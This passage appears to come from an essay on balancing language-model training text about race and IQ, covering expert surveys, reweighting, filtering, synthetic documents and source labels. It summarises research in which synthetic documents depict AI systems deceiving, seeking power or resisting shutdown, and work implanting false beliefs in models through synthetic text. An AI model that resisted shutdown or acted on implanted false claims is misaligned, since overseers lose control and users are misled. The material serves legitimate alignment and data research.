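The first row compares the 46% who included genes with the 15% who did not, and leaves out everyone else. The third row compares 43% with 40%. The last row uses an invented percentage to represent the consensus that Turkheimer and colleagues claim for their view. They were replying to the podcaster Sam Harris, who had claimed an expert consensus for Murray's side.

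The sorting rule matters almost as much as the survey. Two sets of results from a single survey produce 830 hereditarian documents under one rule and 518 under another, although the average opinion hardly changed between the two sets. Turkheimer and colleagues complain that hereditarians often claim only that some of the gap is genetic, then challenge opponents to prove that none of it is. Sorting opinions into "any" and "none" has the same effect, because it groups an expert who suspects a trivial genetic contribution with Jensen. A threshold such as Clark and colleagues' 10% would be better, but most documents don't state a percentage to compare with it.

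These targets also leave out the 24% in 1984 who thought the data were insufficient. If the developer included neutral documents to represent them, the 1,000 documents would be about 54% hereditarian, 18% environmental and 28% neutral.

### Strength of evidence

Expert opinion matters mainly as a guide to the evidence, so a developer might prefer to weigh the evidence directly. Rindermann and colleagues concede in their slides that one empirical study can outweigh any majority opinion.

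Balancing a corpus by the weight of the evidence is difficult because someone has to judge that evidence, and researchers disagree about it. In *Thirty Years of Research on Race Differences in Cognitive Ability*, Rushton and Jensen compared a model in which genes cause none of the Black-white IQ gap with one in which they cause half. They considered ten kinds of evidence, including brain size, interracial adoption and racially mixed ancestry, and concluded that genes play some part. Turkheimer and colleagues reviewed much of the same research and reached the opposite conclusion.

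The two sides also disagree about which evidence is relevant. One reviewer may count all ten kinds, while another may give most weight to studies of whether Black Americans with more European ancestry have higher scores, because these test the genetic explanation more directly than a worldwide table of averages. A developer who adopted either review as the target would be taking a side. A review is a much better target on subjects where nearly all specialists agree about the evidence, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

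### Reliability of sources

By weighting text by source, a developer can avoid judging who is right about the IQ gap. The developer gives more weight to outlets that check and correct what they publish, and applies the same rule to every subject. The hereditarian claim would remain in the corpus, because mainstream journals have published many of the articles on Bird, Jackson and Winston's list.

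Suppose a corpus has 300 fringe documents, 90% of them hereditarian, and 200 mainstream documents, 20% of them hereditarian. Then 310 of the 500 documents (62%) are hereditarian. If the developer samples fringe documents at a tenth of their usual rate, they count as 30 documents, 27 of them hereditarian, and the hereditarian share falls to 67 of 230, or 29%. The developer can do this without labelling each document's position on race and IQ.

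Hereditarians could object that if a taboo keeps their work out of journals, as they claim, weighting by source would predictably carry the journals' bias into the corpus. Environmentalists could object that *Mankind Quarterly* looks like a scholarly journal and that some mainstream journals have been too lenient. Both objections concern how well the outlets check their articles. A developer can investigate this by looking at corrections, review procedures and errors on other subjects, which is difficult but easier than deciding what causes the IQ gap. Weighting by source therefore seems the most defensible of the five targets for training text.

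### The objection that reweighting is not neutral

Any target balance gives the developer some power over what a model learns. A few companies train the models that most people use, so a biased target could influence far more people than a biased newsletter. Their employees may also share political views that affect which experts or outlets they trust. On this argument, a company that reweights text on race and IQ builds its own opinion into the model and presents it as knowledge.

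The usual reply is that an unweighted corpus also contains opinions, in proportions set by whoever writes the most. Suppose 30 advocates each publish 50 posts on the subject and 300 researchers each publish one article. The advocates are 9% of the authors but supply 83% of the documents (1,500 of 1,800) in an unweighted corpus.

This reply shows that the unweighted corpus isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that a developer's target would be fairer. The objection is strongest against targets that refer to the claim, because a developer can choose the survey or review that gives the desired answer. It is weaker against rules that ignore the claim. For example, a developer could count at most five documents by any one author on a subject. The 30 advocates would then supply 150 documents and the researchers 300, so the advocates' share would fall to 33%. The rule would also limit a prolific critic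 of hereditarian work to five documents.

Developers could reduce suspicion by publishing the rule and by choosing it before they know how it affects the disputed claim. They could also ask whether they would keep the rule if it raised the share of text supporting a claim they reject.

### The US order on neutrality

The US government now has a policy on ideological bias in the models it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles:

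1. Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. Ideological neutrality: developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order sets no rule about the content or balance of a training corpus. It applies only to federal purchases and says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A vendor that reweights text on race and IQ would still have to consider it. The order criticises diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes for, among other things, "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". A model that denied the gaps in average scores would probably violate the truth-seeking principle. The requirement to acknowledge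 uncertainty seems more relevant to what a model says about the cause of those gaps.

A developer who reduced the amount of hereditarian text because they disliked the claim might be encoding an ideological judgement. The reduction would be easier to defend if it applied to text from unreliable outlets on every subject. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgements, for instance in a model's specifications or evaluations, so publishing the target balance might help.

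On December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the guidance *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats the two principles but leaves out DEI, which the order had given as its example of an ideological dogma. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary document about the model, system or data. These summaries often describe the training process, but vendors rarely supply all three kinds, so an agency may learn little about the corpus.

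An agency that wants more information may ask about steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy. It may also ask what instructions the model has for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. That would be the most relevant disclosure for race and IQ, but it is optional. Agencies that build their own language models, however, must document how they carried out pretraining.

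Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy told its staff, in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), to include the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A vendor could therefore report that its model is neutral without anyone outside the company checking the balance of its training text.

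### Balance of text and balance of answers

The order focuses on outputs, but any target for balance can be set for either the training text or the model's answers. A target for text sets the share of the corpus that comes from one kind of source or makes one claim, while a target for answers specifies what the model should tell a user. The two need not match, because a model trained on many statements of a claim can still describe it as a minority view. Similarly, a textbook on the history of astronomy may spend most of its pages on theories in which the sun goes round the earth without leading readers to think astronomers still believe them.

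A model that matched the frequencies in its corpus would represent disagreement badly, because each user would see only one side. It would be better for every answer to explain both sides and state how much support each has. To learn this, a model needs text that describes the state of opinion, such as surveys, reviews and encyclopedia articles, as well as text by advocates and critics. Post-training can also teach it to answer this way.

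The disputes over surveys therefore make it harder to set a target for text than a target for answers. A sampling rate has to be a single number, so a developer who relies on surveys must choose between 52%, 83% and the other survey results. A chatbot can report that the surveys disagree, that few people answered the most recent specialist survey, and that the American Psychological Association's task force found no adequate explanation for the gap. That answer would also meet the order's requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, as long as it did not present an even split among respondents as an even split in the evidence.

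## Reweighting and removing text already in the corpus

A developer can reach a target balance without writing new text by changing how often each document appears in training or by removing documents. Reweighting takes few resources for a subject that makes up as little of the corpus as race and IQ. But it depends on accurate labels, and the automatic methods developers use to choose weights would barely detect the subject. Removal seems to work well for keeping a model from learning specialised facts, but less well for attitudes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing either method on text about race and IQ.

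### How sampling weights work

A group's weight is the average number of times that each of its documents appears in training. With a weight of 3, the model sees every document three times. With a weight of 2/3, the software picks two-thirds of the documents at random and skips the rest. A group's effective share is its tokens times its weight, divided by the sum of that product over all groups:

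share of group i = nᵢwᵢ / (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …)

Suppose a corpus holds 600,000 fringe and 400,000 mainstream tokens on race and IQ, and the developer wants one fringe token for every three mainstream ones. Weighting the fringe text by 2/3 and the mainstream text by 3 gives 400,000 fringe and 1,200,000 mainstream tokens, so the fringe share falls from 60% to 25%.

Any two weights with the same ratio produce the same share. The corpus starts with 1.5 fringe tokens for each mainstream token, and the target is one fringe token for every three mainstream tokens, so the mainstream weight has to be 4.5 times the fringe weight.

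| Approach | Fringe weight | Mainstream weight | Fringe tokens | Mainstream tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut fringe text only | 2/9 | 1 | 133,333 | 400,000 |
| Cut one and repeat the other | 2/3 | 3 | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Repeat mainstream text only | 1 | 4.5 | 600,000 | 1,800,000 |

These approaches differ in how much hereditarian text the model is trained on. If 90% of the fringe text and 20% of the mainstream text is hereditarian, as in the earlier example of weighting by source, the corpus starts with 620,000 hereditarian tokens, or 62% of the text on the subject. Weighting fringe text by 2/3 and mainstream text by 3 leaves 600,000 hereditarian tokens but lowers their share to 37.5%. Cutting fringe text without upweighting mainstream text gives the same share with 200,000 hereditarian tokens. The two approaches should have similar effects if a model learns from proportions, but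 cutting fringe text should have the larger effect if the absolute number of documents matters, as it did in the experiments with backdoors.

Labelling errors do more damage in reweighting than in a count, because the weights multiply them. A classifier that recognises 85% of fringe text and 90% of mainstream text would label 90,000 fringe tokens as mainstream, and the model would train on them three times. The fringe share would then be 36% instead of 25%, and the model would train on 610,000 fringe tokens in all, slightly more than before the reweighting. To reach 25% with this classifier, the developer would have to make the mainstream weight about 17 times the fringe weight. The fringe articles mislabelled as mainstream are also likely to be those that look most like scholarship.

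### What repetition costs

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as an equal amount of new text. Their largest model, trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Beyond about 16 passes, repetition added very little.

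They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth. With U different tokens and r repeats after the first pass, it is roughly

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−r/15))]

For three passes, r is 2 and the result is 2.87 × U. The 400,000 mainstream tokens in the example would therefore be worth about 1,150,000 new ones, close to the 1,200,000 that the model sees. However many passes the developer adds, the 400,000 tokens would never be worth more than 16 times as many new ones.

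Newer estimates of the value of repeated text are lower. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with new text in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text, but repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after four or five passes when training was short for the model's size, and after about ten when it was long. Under the older formula, the repeats in five passes would still be worth 88% as much as new text. The difference matters little when text is repeated only a few times, since both studies found that four passes raise the loss only slightly.

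Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated a whole corpus, whereas a developer who reweights one subject repeats a tiny part of it. Chai and Xiong also tested partial repetition. In models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, they took half of the training text from a subset that the model saw twice, which raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. With eight passes over the subset, the increase was 0.022 to 0.034. In further tests on the smallest of these models, they fitted a formula to the cost:

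added loss ∝ f^1.63 × z^0.53

Here f is the fraction of training text from the repeated subset, and z is the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of different tokens in the subset. With the same model, training length and number of passes, making the subset ten times smaller reduces the harm from repetition about thirteenfold. A subject that makes up a millionth of a corpus is far outside the tested range, but three passes over it should not measurably harm the model as a whole.

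Chai and Xiong found that showing the model each batch of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the passes across training. They also found that concentrating repeats on fewer documents gave slightly worse results. It therefore seems better to show the model all the mainstream text three times than to repeat one trusted review thirty times.

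These studies measured how well models predict unseen text, not their output on disputed questions. On race and IQ, the main limit of repetition may be that extra copies of a review add no new arguments. If the mainstream text contains no answer to a particular hereditarian point, tripling its weight will not supply one.

### How developers choose weights

Early developers set weights by hand. According to its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI trained the model on Wikipedia about three times over but used less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. OpenAI also gave extra weight to pages that had been popular on Reddit. In a public imitation of that collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. The extra weight probably favoured mainstream news over fringe sites. It also gave influence to Reddit's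 users, 43% of whom identified as liberal and 19% as conservative in 2016, so a hereditarian could reasonably object that the weights were not neutral.

Xie and colleagues' DoReMi (2023) replaced hand-set weights with learned ones. It works as follows:

1. A small reference model trains on the original mixture of sources.
2. A second small model trains on the same sources, and the program compares the two models' losses on each of them.
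3. The program raises the weight of any source on which the second model lags furthest behind the reference.
4. A full-sized model then trains with the average of the weights from the second model's training.

Suppose two sources each have a weight of 50%, and the second model's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference model's on one and 0.1 higher on the other. In simplified form, the program multiplies the weights by e^0.2 and e^0.1 and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 52.5% and 47.5%. Over many steps, small changes like this can add up to a very different mixture. The program adjusts each source's weight based on how much a model still has to learn from it, regardless of the source's accuracy.

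WebOrganizer sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as Politics, and 24 formats, such as News Article. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (*Organize the Web*, 2025) had a large language model label pages this way, then trained small classifiers to imitate it and used them to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. To choose how much weight to give each category, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to predict test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The tests were MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to physics, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations.

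With the new weights, a model with a billion parameters averaged 54.6% on nine tests, up from 51.6% with the original mixture. But the best mixture depended heavily on the test. Science & Technology made up 4.1% of the corpus, and the search raised its share to 26.3% for MMLU but lowered it to 2.3% for HellaSwag. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" is sensitive to the choice of test.

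Text on race and IQ would fall into several categories, since WebOrganizer puts social issues under Politics and biology under Science & Technology. Wettig and colleagues multiply the share for a topic by the share for a format to combine the two sets of weights. The table applies their published shares for a mixture that targets both tests. The classifications are guesses, and the multipliers assume that topic and format are independent.

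| Text about race and IQ | Likely topic and format | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report on a dispute | Politics, News Article | × 0.4 |
| Forum thread | Politics, Comment Section | × 0.9 |
| Newsletter post on social policy | Politics, Personal Blog | × 1.0 |
| Newsletter post on genetics | Science & Technology, Personal Blog | × 5 |

These weights would unintentionally cut newspaper coverage by more than half and give an advocate's post about genetics five times its original weight. They would also increase the weight of science journal articles several times over, on both sides of the dispute. The fringe share could rise or fall, depending on how much text fell into each category.

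Developers of more recent open models take most of their text from web crawls and then adjust it. Wettig and colleagues note that Meta, when training Llama 3, used classifiers to reduce kinds of text that are over-represented on the web. Many developers also raise the share of instructive and specialised text in a final phase of training. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Deep Ignorance* on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion from a richer mixture.

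Developers also routinely compare mixtures in short trial runs before the full one. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show why this can fail when good text is scarce. A trial run with a sixteenth of the tokens repeats a small source a sixteenth as often, so it doesn't reveal the harm from repetition. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text in such a trial was 85 percentage points away from the best mixture in the full run. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the Wikipedia articles to a sixteenth, to keep the number of repeats the same, the error fell to 10 points. On their smallest model, though, a single trial of this kind did worse than an ordinary one. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, extrapolating from two ordinary trials of different lengths gave an error of 9 points and used 19% of the full run's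 tokens.

Matching the number of repeats would be hard for race and IQ. In the example, a sixteenth of the mainstream text is 25,000 tokens, or little more than two journal articles. A trial with so little text could match the number of repeats but couldn't represent the whole literature.

### Why automatic weights miss a small subject

Methods that minimise average loss gain almost nothing by reweighting text on a small subject. Suppose text on race and IQ makes up one million of a corpus's trillion tokens. If better weights reduced the model's loss on that text by 10%, its average loss across the corpus would fall by about one part in ten million. Chai and Xiong treated differences below 0.002 bits per byte as too small to measure. At a typical average loss of about 1 bit per byte, the improvement would be about 20,000 times smaller than that threshold.

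Benchmarks have a similar limitation, because a method that optimises test scores would respond to the balance of text on race and IQ only if the tests included questions about it with agreed answers. Even if a test included a few such questions, for instance on whether heritability within groups explains gaps between them, answering them correctly would barely change the total score. Wettig and colleagues add that their categories don't capture factual errors, and that their predicted weights are sensitive to chance because they come from relatively few small models.

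Weighting whole websites would at least separate some fringe outlets from mainstream ones. According to Wettig and colleagues, Thrush and colleagues ranked almost 10,000 groups of web pages, mostly divided by website, by how well each predicted benchmark scores. But most websites are too small to weight individually. The corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled included 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. A developer could give all the small sites one shared weight, but then many fringe and mainstream personal blogs would be weighted the same.

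A site's weight also applies to everything on it. If Wikipedia has 300 million tokens in a corpus and 150,000 of them concern race and IQ, tripling its weight adds 300,000 tokens on the subject and nearly 600 million on everything else. A low weight for a newsletter platform would reduce text from advocates, their critics and people writing about unrelated subjects. To change the balance on race and IQ specifically, a developer has to find the documents on the subject, then weight them by outlet.

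### Removing a subject before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would stay ignorant of a subject if developers took it out of the corpus. They chose biological knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters with and without the relevant text. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject.
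2. A classifier read those documents and rejected the ones it judged to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they evaluated each possible answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail after much less further training.

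But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They performed well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of chosen material, made the models worse at using such passages. None of the defences worked against further training combined with supplied passages.

The results cover one subject, rely on multiple-choice questions, and come from models that are weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biology to teach the models wrong answers, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents sometimes raised the models' scores on the real questions.

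### When unwanted text helps

Removing offensive text has had less consistent results. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but also recognised toxicity better and were easier to make less toxic in post-training. The additional toxic text seemed to give the models an internal representation of toxicity that was less mixed up with other concepts, so methods for suppressing toxicity could act on it without disturbing as much else. The benefit can shrink if there is too much toxic text, and the study does not establish how much is best.

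O'Brien and colleagues cite similar work by Maini and colleagues, who found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. To reconcile these findings with their own, they speculate that knowledge differs from propensities. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model that has never seen them can't reproduce it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a harmful request, doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. Nobody has established where the boundary between the two lies.

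### What removal would do to race and IQ

Text on race and IQ can teach a model both specific claims and propensities. Lynn's figure for Sierra Leone is a precise claim found on relatively few pages, so filtering those pages should keep a model from reciting it. The inference from average scores to genes is more like a propensity. Mainstream text says that IQ is moderately heritable and that racial groups differ in their average scores, and a model that has learned both facts could make the inference without ever having read Charles Murray. Filtering would make this more likely if it also removed the wheat-field example, which explains why the inference fails.

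A keyword filter would probably also remove rebuttals of hereditarian claims, because critics use the same words as the people they criticise. A list containing "race", "IQ" and "heritability" would catch hereditarian articles, replies to them, and many ordinary papers on psychology and genetics. The more completely the filter removed the claims, the more rebuttals it would remove. General filters already discard harmless text by mistake, but this one would mistakenly discard the text that a developer most wants to keep.

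The resulting model could not explain the dispute to a student who asked about *The Bell Curve*, or tell a reader what was wrong with a hereditarian argument. It might refuse, give a vague answer or make something up. It would also be poor at evaluating text on the subject, much as the models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. The comparison is loose, because a calm argument about test scores isn't toxic in the usual sense.

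Web search would make the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues' models relied on supplied passages for information about the subject they had never learned, and a chatbot without any training text on race and IQ would depend on whatever pages its search returned. If the user's question used a phrase that only advocates use, those pages might all be fringe. By removing the text, the developer would have replaced an imbalance in the corpus with a complete void in the model, which search results would then fill. A chatbot that searched only a vetted collection of pages would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the pages, and the model would still lack the background to answer a new objection. Circuit breaking would not help, because the chatbot would then struggle to discuss even a good article that the user had pasted in.

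Removing only fringe text would do less harm. In the earlier example, 400,000 mainstream tokens would remain, 80,000 of them hereditarian, so the model would still be trained on both the claim and the case against it. But the corpus would contain few examples of how advocates write for a popular audience, and the model might not recognise their slogans or the errors that circulate mainly in newsletters. Giving fringe text a low weight would keep some of these examples. Complete removal seems easiest to defend for duplicates, spam and tables of retracted figures, which add little that a critical article doesn't already quote.

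### How to measure success

A fall in the number of hereditarian answers is a poor measure of success, because a model that refused every question, or had never heard of the dispute, would get a perfect score. A better test would check whether the model can:

1. set out the strongest hereditarian argument and the main reply in terms that each side would accept
2. explain why high heritability within two groups leaves the cause of the gap between them open
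3. report the size of the gaps and the results of expert surveys, including how few people responded
4. reject a national IQ figure that has no sound basis
5. find the errors in a fringe article that the user supplies, without rejecting its accurate statements
6. give consistent answers to questions about "race and IQ" and the "achievement gap".

People from both camps should write the questions and mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. The test should also cover unrelated subjects, in case the new weights made the model worse at those.

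To find out whether reweighting caused a change, researchers would have to train at least two models that differed only in the weights. A third model would be useful as a control, because weights of 2/3 and 3 change the balance of text on the subject and also increase the total from 1 million tokens to 1.6 million. If the control gave all the text on race and IQ a weight of 1.6, it would also train on 1.6 million tokens, but with the original 60% fringe share. A difference between the control and the reweighted model would then come from the balance.

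Chance could also produce a difference between the models. Researchers would need nearly 400 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hereditarian answers from 60% to 50%. Those answers would describe only that pair of models, and two training runs can differ simply because of the random order of the text. Separating the effect of reweighting from this random variation would therefore take several runs of each kind.

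A small team could run the experiment at much lower cost by starting from a partly trained open model and reweighting only the final phase. In a final phase of 50 billion tokens, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, 1.6 million tokens on race and IQ would be 0.003% of the text, eleven times their share of the whole training run. Text near the end of training may affect a model differently from text spread throughout it, so if this experiment showed an effect, researchers would still have to repeat it with the new weights in place from the start.

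## Adding new text and labelling sources

Reweighting and removal apply only to existing text. Authors can also add new text, and developers can label each document with its source. Both approaches leave fringe text in the corpus. Experiments on other subjects suggest that added text can greatly change a model's answers, whether or not the text is true, while the effects of labels are less certain.

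### Filling the void with better pages

Golebiewski and boyd argued that search companies couldn't solve the problem by removing bad pages, because new ones would appear unless somebody supplied good pages to replace them. After Dylann Roof's manifesto became public, news coverage gave search engines other pages to return for "black on white crime". White nationalists then began promoting the phrase "white victims of crimes by blacks". Golebiewski and boyd therefore wanted search companies and authors to look for risky phrases in advance. boyd recalls for Data & Society that they also held events where comedians, content creators and advocacy groups helped create material for particular voids.

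Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Data Void Exploits*, measured whether disinformation or counter-content was ahead in search results. Their program searches for a phrase as of successive past dates and has ChatGPT sort the top 50 results into disinformation, counter-content and irrelevant pages. It then adds up 1/rank for each side, so pages in first and fourth place score 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, more than the 1.03 for pages in second, third and fifth place. One case was Nellie Ohr, who was named in a conspiracy theory about the investigation of Donald Trump's links with Russia. Pages supporting the theory filled the results first, and the rankings took two years to settle. The counter-content ranked highest when large news outlets debunked the theory.

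Mannino and colleagues also simulated contests, using Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for the web. Each side had a fixed pool of pages and could add one per turn. 95% of the time, a mitigator who always added the page likely to rank highest did better than one who chose at random. This figure compares the mitigator's two strategies, not how often the mitigator outranked the other side. The better strategy also depends on influential pages, which take more resources to add. The researchers note that the game applies to any competing narratives, so hereditarians could use the same strategy.

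One high-ranking page can greatly affect what people find in a search, but shifting the balance of a corpus takes a large volume of text. In the earlier example of 600,000 fringe and 400,000 mainstream tokens, authors would have to add 1.4 million mainstream tokens to bring the fringe share down from 60% to 25%. At three words for every four tokens, that is about 700 articles of 1,500 words. If a quality filter kept only 80% of the articles, they would have to write about 875.

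It is unclear who would write the new text. Specialists know the subject best, but some, like Turkheimer, don't want to review the research on group differences in detail. Volunteers may be more willing because they already have strong views. A professional society or textbook publisher could pay science writers and have researchers from both camps check their work, though it would have to accept the controversy that followed.

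Paywalls and crawler blocks could also keep the new articles out of the corpus. An open university page or encyclopedia article would be more likely to get in, especially if it was long and impersonal enough to pass a quality classifier. It should use the advocates' terms as well as mainstream ones such as "achievement gap", or the advocates' terms will still appear mainly in their own writing. Authors could also give their text directly to developers.

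### The Alignment Pretraining experiments

Developers can also have language models write the missing text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the nearest controlled test, which concerned text about AI. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and the team wanted to know whether such text makes a model more likely to choose similar actions. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion from a richer mixture:

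1. The baseline model trained on ordinary text.
2. The filtered model trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI.
3. The third model trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI systems, which deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown.
4. The fourth trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

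The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the third and fourth models' training text. They included research papers, news articles and science fiction.

The team tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The team used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

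| Model | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, other scenarios | After post-training, covered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding documents about good behaviour worked much better than filtering, and the effect spread to the other scenarios. Post-training narrowed the gap with the baseline from 36 to 22 percentage points.

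After post-training, the model that had trained on documents about misaligned AI had a misalignment rate of 27%, below the baseline's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct, as the research on toxic text also suggests. But when they added documents about misaligned AI only in an extra final stage, about 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time before post-training and 46% after. Documents about aligned AI also worked when added only in the final stage. With about a tenth as many of them, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15%, close to the 13% in the table.

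The documents about aligned AI lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. Fictional stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well, perhaps because so much of their text was plot and scenery. The stories also resembled the test scenarios less, so the main results may depend partly on how closely the documents resemble the test. The team trained each model only once, used two-option questions, and left out some of the post-training methods that leading developers use.

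### From AI behaviour to a disputed fact

The amounts of text in these experiments are relevant to race and IQ, even though one percent of a corpus is thousands of times more text than the subject is likely to have. The synthetic documents were spread over thousands of scenarios, so each scenario had about 2 million tokens of a given kind, twice the total on race and IQ in the earlier example. But the scenarios resembled one another, so documents about one probably affected the answers to others.

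The content of the documents may also be adapted to race and IQ. In many of them, an AI system considers the misaligned action and then rejects it for stated reasons. A comparable document would explain the hereditarian argument before answering it, so a model would learn the argument and the reply together.

The main difference is that a developer has to decide how its model should behave, and documents describing that behavior become accurate if the model imitates them. A claim about the cause of the IQ gap doesn't become any truer when a model repeats it. The closest equivalent would be documents about how a good AI system answers questions on race and IQ. They could show it reporting the size of the gap, explaining what heritability can't establish, and describing how far specialists disagree. This would teach the model how to answer without requiring the developer to settle the cause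 of the gap.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they took a post-trained model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the claim, mixed with an equal number of web pages. The models repeated most of the claims, used them in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them in debates with another model. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

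Models generally began to learn the claims with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Both the hereditarian and the environmental claim are presumably plausible to a model trained on text from both sides, so synthetic documents could strengthen either one. A change in the model's answers would not be evidence that the new answers were correct.

### Risks of machine-written text

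Synthetic text is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 20 million tokens on a single claim, twenty times all the text on race and IQ in the earlier example. An advocate could afford this as easily as a developer could, but the advocate's pages would still have to be crawled and get through deduplication and filters. A developer can add documents directly to the corpus.

Uniform phrasing is a risk because language models tend to produce similar documents from similar instructions. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of distinct instructions while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks. A model trained on thousands of near-copies of the wheat-field example might therefore recite it perfectly and pass an audit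 that uses only direct questions, yet miss the same mistake in a new argument about adoption.

Errors can spread in the same way. Slocum and colleagues generated all the documents for a claim from one detailed description. If a description like this gave a wrong figure for the size of the IQ gap, every document could repeat it. Krestnikov's experiments suggested that training may do little to correct such a consistent error. The trained model may also be unable to help find it. When Slocum and colleagues asked their models to identify the falsehood in a passage supporting a false claim, the models usually failed unless the claim was very implausible.

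A developer could also become the main author on the subject. In the example, adding 1.4 million tokens to the existing million lowers the fringe share to 25%, but the developer has then written 58% of the text. With 20 million new tokens, the developer's share rises to 95%. Most of what a model learns about race and IQ would still come from one author, now the developer. Text from many human authors avoids this better than a large synthetic collection. If a developer uses synthetic documents, it should publish them so that hereditarians and their critics can check them, and keep their number small relative to the human text.

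A model may also bring up its new material when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues found that their models mentioned the false claim too readily in unrelated answers unless the training included ordinary web pages and a marker before each synthetic document. It would be a serious failure for a chatbot to mention racial gaps in IQ to someone asking about school admissions, even if everything it said was accurate. Machine-written pages can also end up in other developers' training data, as Grokipedia's might.

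### Labelling each document's source

A source label is a short piece of text that a developer puts before a document, such as the address of the website it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a method they call MeCo:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows the name of its website, such as Wikipedia's address. The model learns to predict the document but not the label.
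2. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also works without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo. The second stage was necessary, because a model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3% when the prompts had no labels.

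Labelling the prompt with a source also changed the answers. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A Wikipedia label made its writing less toxic. A developer could similarly label prompts about race and IQ as coming from a mainstream source.

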